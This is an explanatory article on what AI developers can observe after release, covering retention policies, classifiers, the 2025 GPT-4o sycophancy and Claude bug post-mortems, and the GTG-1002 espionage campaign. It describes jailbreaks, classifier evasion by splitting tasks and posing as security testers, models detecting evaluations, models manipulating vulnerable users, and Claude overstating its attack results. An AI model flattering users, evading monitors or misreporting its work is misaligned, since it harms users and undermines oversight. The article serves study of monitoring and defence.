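# What AI developers learn about their models after release, and what they miss

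## What a developer can see after a model is released

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after it has gone into service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term broadly to cover tracking, evaluation, data collection and any other measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use. Much of this work falls to the developer, the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude.

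After release, a developer has only a few ways to learn what its model does. Its servers record usage data, and it runs automated checks for abuse. Users rate answers and complain about them. Some developers pay outsiders to find flaws (a "bug bounty"), and researchers and journalists send unsolicited reports. Customers, meaning organisations that use the model under a business contract, may or may not let the developer look at their traffic. A signal is any information from real use that could reveal harm, misuse or a fault. Which signals reach the developer depends heavily on where the model runs and who stands between the developer and the user.

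Developers also test their models before release, but testing does not replace these signals, because nobody can list every use in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, cites work in which researchers got round a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models that behave differently in use can also get similar scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. In one experiment described in the same review, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. For agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a consistent gap between how they perform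 on benchmarks and what they do reliably on real tasks.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity suggested it recognized an evaluation in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real Claude conversations whose users had opted in. These figures make a good test result weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but they don't show whether the model behaved worse outside the tests.

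### One prompt, from the user to the model and back

According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects a ChatGPT account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. When someone sends a question, their browser or phone also sends an IP address, the time of the request and details of the device, and OpenAI estimates a rough location from the address. Automatic records like these, along with request counts and error reports, are called telemetry. Telemetry does not show what the person asked, but it can help link one request to another, which is useful when someone uses several accounts.

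A developer can also see the prompt itself, with any attached files or images. The prompt and the model's answer are content, while data about them, such as the time, length or account number, are metadata. The distinction matters in contracts because a developer can promise to delete content and still keep metadata. OpenAI's documentation for its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) counts a safety score computed from a customer's text as metadata, so the score can be kept after the text is deleted. Anthropic also keeps such scores under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request.

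Such scores come from a classifier, a program, often a smaller model, that rates a prompt or an output for a type of harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, describes several ways to build one:

- A developer can simply ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. This is easy to set up, but it adds cost and delay to every request.
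- A model trained specially for the job usually costs less to run, and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it.
- A linear probe is cheaper still. It reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, and so may catch a problem that the text does not show. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

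When a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can inspect its activations as well as the visible text. The developer can also inspect the chain of thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

Before answering, a model may call a tool to search the web, run code, or click through a website. Whoever runs the tool has the evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run on Anthropic's servers from tools that run on the customer's side. When Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's containers, Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. When Claude operates a customer's computer, the screenshots and files stay with the customer, and Anthropic receives only what passes through the conversation. Outside services that a customer connects to the model keep their own logs under their own policies. A developer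 trying to reconstruct what an agent did may therefore have the agent's side of the exchange but no direct record of its effects.

The developer can check the answer again before it reaches the user. For checks that raise concern, the Frontier Model Forum lists responses that include blocking or changing the answer, ending the session, passing the text to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. The user may then rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Ratings are direct evidence of what users thought of an answer, but they come only from users who choose to give them, and a person who has just obtained something forbidden has no reason to complain.

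What a developer can see after the model has answered depends on retention, the keeping of prompts and outputs for a set time. By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to protect its services or other people. Abuse monitoring means automated checks on prompts and outputs, with human review of some flagged cases. The log may include prompts, responses and classifier scores. It covers most of the API, though OpenAI lists no such retention for a few functions, such as audio transcription. OpenAI separately keeps "application state", the data a feature needs to work. For example, it keeps a stored conversation until the customer deletes it.

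In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* committed the company to deleting API prompts and outputs within 30 days. By November, its API documentation stated that it did not keep conversation text by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention. If a classifier flags text, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps data attached to a user's rating for five years. Anthropic may therefore still know that a conversation scored as a violation after it can no longer read the text.

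### Misuse, misbehaviour and faults

Misuse is when a person uses the model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, while misbehaviour is when the model acts against its instructions or its developer's intent. The same methods can detect both, but the evidence tends to be in different places. If someone asks for help with ransomware, the prompt is evidence of misuse. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a database and the agent deletes it, the prompt is harmless and only the tool calls show the problem. An ordinary technical fault, such as a server error that makes answers worse, may not trigger any safety classifier, and the developer may learn of it only through ratings and complaints.

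Even misuse is often hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each variation looks like a minor failure when checked alone, so recognizing the attack takes cross-request detection, which looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related weakness in classifiers built on prompted language models, which an attacker can evade by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Comparing requests requires keeping some data from each of them for a while, which is the main reason developers and privacy-minded customers argue about retention.

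### Five routes to the same model

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three roles. The developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, and an application developer builds the product that people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. In Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo is the application developer and receives its learners' usage data. The host also processes that data, but application developers and users often expect it to treat the data as private.

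The table gives a rough comparison of what reaches the developer by each route. Individual contracts vary.

| Route | Prompts and answers | Who is using the model | What else reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Developer holds them, often until the user deletes them | Account, device and rough location | Ratings and complaints, directly from users |
| Developer's own API | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default; far less under ZDR | The customer; its end users only so far as the customer identifies them | Classifier scores, usage counts, the customer's own reports |
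| Cloud reseller | Developer or cloud company, depending on the service | Often the cloud company's account records | Whatever the agreement between the two companies provides for |
| Customer's isolated network | Customer only | Customer only | What the customer chooses, or has agreed, to pass on |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Public reports and other indirect signs |

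For ordinary business use, developers lose the most visibility between the first two rows, from the app to the API. A developer that sells API access knows which company is paying but may not know who typed a given prompt. The paying company has that information and also receives the end user's complaints.

The cloud row combines services on which different companies process the customer's data. Anthropic is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry or through Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud. Amazon is the processor when they use Amazon Bedrock, a separate service. Google's cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, so two customers using the same model on the same cloud can have their records held by different companies.

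When a model runs entirely inside a customer's isolated network, no telemetry can reach the developer, even if the customer's administrators log every request. The developer then depends on what its contract entitles it to ask for and on what the customer is willing to tell it.

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, usually learns little about its use, even through a contract. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how developers lose any central point of observation after the download, which leaves them with indirect signals such as abuse of similar models on their own API. But as Stein and colleagues point out, many people run open-weight models on rented cloud servers, where a host still receives and processes the usage data. Nobody can collect such data at scale when people run the models on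 their own hardware, because those hosts are too small and scattered.

### Three kinds of information

Ideally, a developer would know much more than it can learn from its own logs. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) divides post-release information into three kinds, according to the question each answers.

Model integration and usage information covers which companies build on a model, and in which industries and countries. Hosts usually hold this information, such as the number of requests from each sector. Application usage information covers how people use the resulting products, such as to screen CVs or seek therapy, and how far the model operates other software. Application developers are usually best placed to collect it. Impact and incident information covers the resulting harm, including slower effects on jobs or inequality, as well as near-misses.

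Developers' own systems capture the last kind worst. A job applicant who is rejected after a model misjudges her CV has no account with the developer and may not know that a model was involved. The developer could learn of her case only if someone outside noticed it and traced it back. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link the three kinds, so that a report of harm leads to the usage behind it. They also warn that if governments require companies to publish counts of refused requests and closed accounts, companies will have a reason to detect less misuse.

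*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same three categories and finds the data thin in all of them. Figures on model use are limited, and researchers often have to piece them together from surveys and voluntary disclosures. Developers and application makers collect application data inconsistently and seldom to a common standard. The public incident databases depend on volunteers and are incompatible with one another. Rao and colleagues, who cite Stein and Dunlop among related work, instead sort monitoring into six categories by purpose, including security, compliance and whether the system still works as intended. Their list is helpful for an organisation planning its own monitoring, but the older three categories are better suited to asking who holds the evidence.

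### Four questions to ask of a case

When something goes wrong after release, it helps to ask four things separately.

What a developer can see after release depends partly on whether anyone recorded it, and on who did. A complete log on a customer's server doesn't help the developer unless the customer shares it.

Developers store far more text than people could read, so they notice a problem only if a classifier flags it, a search finds it or someone complains. They also have to notice it before the log is deleted. If a log is kept for 30 days and the first complaint comes on day 40, the record has already been deleted.

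A high classifier score is a reason to look further, but an investigator can learn little from the score alone. To find out what happened, the investigator generally needs the text, permission to read it, and enough account data to connect it with other requests.

A developer that finds a problem can close an account, repair a fault, retrain the model, warn other companies or go to the police. These steps differ a lot in reach. Someone whose account is closed may open another the same day. Correcting a model protects people who use the developer's hosted version but doesn't change copies that others have already downloaded.

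## Two faults of 2025 that users noticed: ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's degraded answers

OpenAI can observe ChatGPT more closely than any of its other products, yet in April 2025 it released an update that flattered people. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Customers began reporting faults in Claude in early August, and Anthropic spent weeks tracking them down. Nobody was misusing either model. Both companies then published post-mortems explaining what had failed and why.

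### Four days in April

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, the company began rolling out an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

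The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people or praise them regardless of merit. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

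Users' ratings had helped shape the update. In this stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals represent qualities such as correctness, safety and what users like. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

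OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with people who still have the old one. The company looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

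OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn approval, as measured by thumbs ratings, and then treated approval in the A/B test as a reason to release it. If approval was a poor guide to quality, this test was poorly suited to showing that.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, and some of them had doubts. In OpenAI's account, a few testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The newspaper's sources remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that the team had found HH off, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave favourable numbers more weight than some people's impressions.

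After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Part of the reason users liked the model in the trial and hated it a few days later may be that they were judging different things. Someone in an A/B test sees one pleasant answer at a time. Once the model was public, people could compare answers and see that it praised everybody, or check by typing in a silly business idea. The people who complained were also a self-selected group, and probably knew the product better than most. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback, among other things, that weekend, but it does not report whether the thumbs ratings ever fell.

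### How approval can rise while answers get worse

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a model one question and rate the answer. Of these, 9,000 ask something routine, such as how to write a spreadsheet formula, and 80% of them approve of the answer whichever version of the model they get. The other 1,000 describe a bad plan and ask for an opinion. Half of them approve if the model points out the problem, and 90% approve if it endorses the plan.

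The old version endorses 300 of the bad plans. It receives 7,200 approvals on routine questions and 620 on the plans, for an approval rate of 78.2%. The new version endorses 900 of the bad plans. It receives the same 7,200 approvals on routine questions and 860 on the plans, for a rate of 80.6%. Approval rises by 2.4 percentage points only because the model endorses three times as many bad plans.

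More raters wouldn't help here, because the votes measure whether people liked an answer when they read it. Someone who quits a job on the model's advice may regret it months after voting, and if the advice was about a quarrel, the other person involved doesn't get to vote.

The example assumes that people approve more of endorsement than of criticism, which has decent experimental support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair matters. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality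 and were more willing to use it again. Return visits, the other measure on which HH had done well, can therefore favour a sycophantic model, as ratings can.

Ratings from ordinary use fit this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises conversations without people reading them. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

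Very few users vote on answers, and those who do may differ from those who don't, which adds selection bias. Suppose another 10,000 users, of whom 6,000 like the model and 4,000 dislike it. If 1% of each group votes, the developer gets 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so approval is 60% among voters, as it is among all users. Then an update pleases fewer people, 5,500, but pleases them so much that 2% of them vote, while the unhappy 4,500 still vote at 1%. The developer now gets 110 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down, so approval among voters rises to 71% even though approval among all users has fallen to 55%.

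This problem also affects comparisons over time. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether worrying conversations had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary chats long enough for that comparison, so they sampled more than 500,000 chats that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. The share of worrying conversations rose, especially after May 2025. They could not say why. Claude might have changed, people might have come to trust it more, or different kinds of users might have started rating chats.

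Meta's researchers found that even a rare form of user feedback can change a model's behavior considerably. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages in the Meta AI chatbot receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, often when someone is ending a conversation warmly. The team trained a second model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then ran a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The version trained with the most weight on predicted hearts received 28% more of them, but the team's separate scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The team also found that pushing this training too far could produce a model that ended conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor sometimes gave proper refusals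 low scores, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

Averages are least useful for detecting harms that affect few users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o did this. But if a model treated 2% of real users badly, average approval would fall by at most two percentage points even if they all objected, and it would rise if they enjoyed the treatment.

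OpenAI had a problem of this rarer kind, and neither ratings nor the public outcry revealed its extent. In March 2025, before HH, its chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. This estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, but OpenAI had the conversations all along and got the estimate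 only after it checked them for such signs.

### Three bugs in Claude

Users were right from the start that Claude's answers had got worse, but their reports looked like the usual complaints. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. The bugs overlapped in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them.

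The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

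Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the same users were often affected repeatedly. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer on the big cloud platforms. Anthropic says the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and was under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

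The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers using Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. With this configuration, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

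The third bug was the hardest to find. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also hidden a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault came and went depending on what the chip had just done and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing that users' reports matched the bug. Engineers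 never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Of the three bugs, Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing bug.

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases, but none of these caught the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in a pass. A low error rate is also hard to detect in a benchmark score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks that a model usually passes 80% of the time, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from run to run. If 0.8% of requests went wrong and every one of them failed, the score would drop by less than one point. If 16% went wrong, the drop could have been obvious, but only in a test that ran on the live servers at the right time, and Anthropic was not running its quality tests there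 continuously. It also had no good way to match complaints to recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked routine.

### Conversations the engineers could not open

The obvious next step would have been to read some of the bad answers, but Anthropic's internal controls restrict when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, highlighted Anthropic's acknowledgement that its privacy practices kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

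A thumbs-down therefore tells Anthropic that a user was unhappy and makes it easier for an engineer to see why. If a customer only complains on a public forum, the company learns of the complaint but may still be unable to read the conversation behind it. Designated members of Anthropic's Trust & Safety team can open conversations when enforcing its usage policy requires it, but that exception doesn't cover a faulty answer, such as one with a stray Thai word, which breaks no policy.

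How long these faults lasted depended a good deal on whether software could detect them. In January 2026, another configuration problem upset Anthropic's load balancing and overloaded some of its servers, so Opus 4.5 users got error messages. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours in total. Software can count failed requests without reading them. In August 2025, the degraded answers had counted as successful requests, and the first fix came 30 days after the routing bug began.

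OpenAI took about three days to decide to withdraw its update. Its problem was easier to diagnose than Anthropic's because everyone was using the same faulty model and the fault was obvious in the text. It was also easier to fix, since OpenAI could restore the old version. At Anthropic, one customer could get bad answers for a week while a colleague noticed nothing, and there were three causes to separate. OpenAI's summary statistics had been misleadingly favorable before release. Anthropic's were too coarse to reveal the problem, so it had to work from individual complaints that contradicted one another.

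### What the companies changed, and the faults of 2026

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a model is testers' judgment. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effects to be small.

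These steps address the decision that went wrong. The rollback undid less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, which was itself among "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Users had reacted to a sudden change, and the company reversed roughly that much. It also still had a commercial interest in return visits. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

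A sillier episode, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), gives some idea of how the company now handles side effects of training. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025 users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but this didn't look alarming. When mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been favouring creature words, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use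 the setting. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too.

Again, a reward had an effect that nobody intended, and complaints prompted the investigation. The investigators had a great advantage over their colleagues of the year before, because a computer can count the word "goblin" across all of ChatGPT's traffic, while flattery can't be found by searching for one word.

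Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added checks for stray characters, built more sensitive quality tests, and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and was merely relying more on evaluations.

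Anthropic had to publish another post-mortem seven months later. By April 2026 some users had cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Others accused the company of pretending that nothing was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) stresses how much the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

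Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three overlapping causes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays for most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.
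- On 26 March, engineers tried to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had turned up no problem, but when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on 20 April.

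The investigation began much as it had in 2025. The first reports were hard to tell from normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults at first. Some of the earlier work may have helped, since the company could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the model, where it had lost weeks the year before, were unaffected. This time the faults were in the program wrapped around the model. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning had passed code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole program, so the remedy the critic had wanted in 2025 wouldn't have been enough. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside Anthropic, had also hidden the bug from the engineers looking for it.

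Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. It has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to roll out more slowly any change that might make the model less capable. It thanked the people who helped find the three faults by using Claude Code's /feedback command or posting specific examples online that its engineers could reproduce.

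## The espionage campaign of 2025: how abuse monitoring finds an attacker

Developers can learn about a chatbot's bad answers from user complaints, but someone using the chatbot to break into a government agency has no reason to report it. The developer has to find that person through abuse monitoring or a tip from outside.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the activity and concluded, with high confidence, that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, calls the group GTG-1002. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed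 that a handful of the attempts had succeeded.

### How the group used Claude

The group's human operators picked the targets. They had built software that broke each attack into small technical jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Claude used mostly ordinary open-source security tools to map networks, look for weaknesses, test stolen passwords and sort stolen data by intelligence value.

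Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic writes that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking into it. The company based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. "Tactical" work also seems to leave out building the software, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

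Anthropic first wrote in the announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, which is still much faster than people could work.

To get round Claude's training, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. They gave Claude tasks that each looked reasonable alone and hid the wider purpose. This disguise is also hard for a classifier to detect, because real security testers send many of the same requests.

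### From the first flag to the bans

OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators' own work, as Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.

Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002's attack because the attack was sustained. It did not disclose which check detected the attack or when the group first used Claude, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign went unnoticed. Klein told CyberScoop that the usage logs showed the hackers mostly working from nine to six, taking weekends off and apparently stopping for a Chinese holiday. An investigator would probably need several weeks of logs to see such a routine, which suggests that the group had been active for some time before mid-September.

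During the ten days, the investigators had to find the group's other accounts. Anthropic has not explained how it linked them. The investigators also used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. They banned accounts as they identified them instead of waiting until they knew the full extent of the operation. An early ban stops some of the harm sooner but warns the attackers, who may switch to accounts that the investigators have not found yet.

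The logs were not entirely reliable evidence either, because Claude often overstated its results to the operators. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and so would anyone reading the logs afterwards. A message in which Claude reports breaking into a database shows that the group tried, but confirming the break-in takes other evidence, ideally from the victim.

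Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The notice probably mattered more than the bans to organisations the group had already broken into. In one case Anthropic reported, Claude created a hidden user account on the victim's system, and there were signs that the group had passed lasting access on to other teams. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have shut those teams out. Anthropic has not published how many victims it told, or how soon.

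Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, a developer has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its classifier flags 95% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the innocent ones.

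| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 1 in 106. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious accounts that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then

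share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result is low because the base rate, *p*, is one in 10,000. Catching all 100 attackers instead of 95 would barely raise the result. Reducing false flags would help much more, but to get even half its flags right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,500.

If the developer banned every flagged account, it would lock out 9,999 innocent customers to stop 95 attackers. Reviewing every flag by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take about 2,500 hours. The developer can instead put a second filter between the classifier and the reviewers, such as a slower, more expensive model that reads more of each account's history. Suppose this filter passes on 80 of the 95 malicious accounts but only 200 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The reviewers then have 280 accounts to read, which takes 70 hours, and more than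 a quarter of them are malicious. But 20 attackers now escape instead of five.

This example overstates how well the second filter works, because the people who set off the classifier are not a random sample of customers. Many will be security professionals, students on hacking courses or programmers repairing a vulnerable system, and their histories may still look suspicious on a closer reading. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website can be innocent or part of an abuse campaign, depending on the context. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* describes how the company therefore looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour.

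Choosing which patterns to look for is hard too. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the accounts' behaviour with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gave each actor a risk score. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, but it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Several low-risk actors had used more. GTG-1002 was unusual because Claude carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, and a filter that ranked accounts by the number of techniques would have missed that. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect that kind of behaviour.

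Anthropic has also started automatically blocking some requests to its most capable models, including requests to develop ransomware or extract large amounts of data. These blocks happen before a human can review the request, so mistakes directly affect users. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic instead has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models.

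### The critics of Anthropic's report

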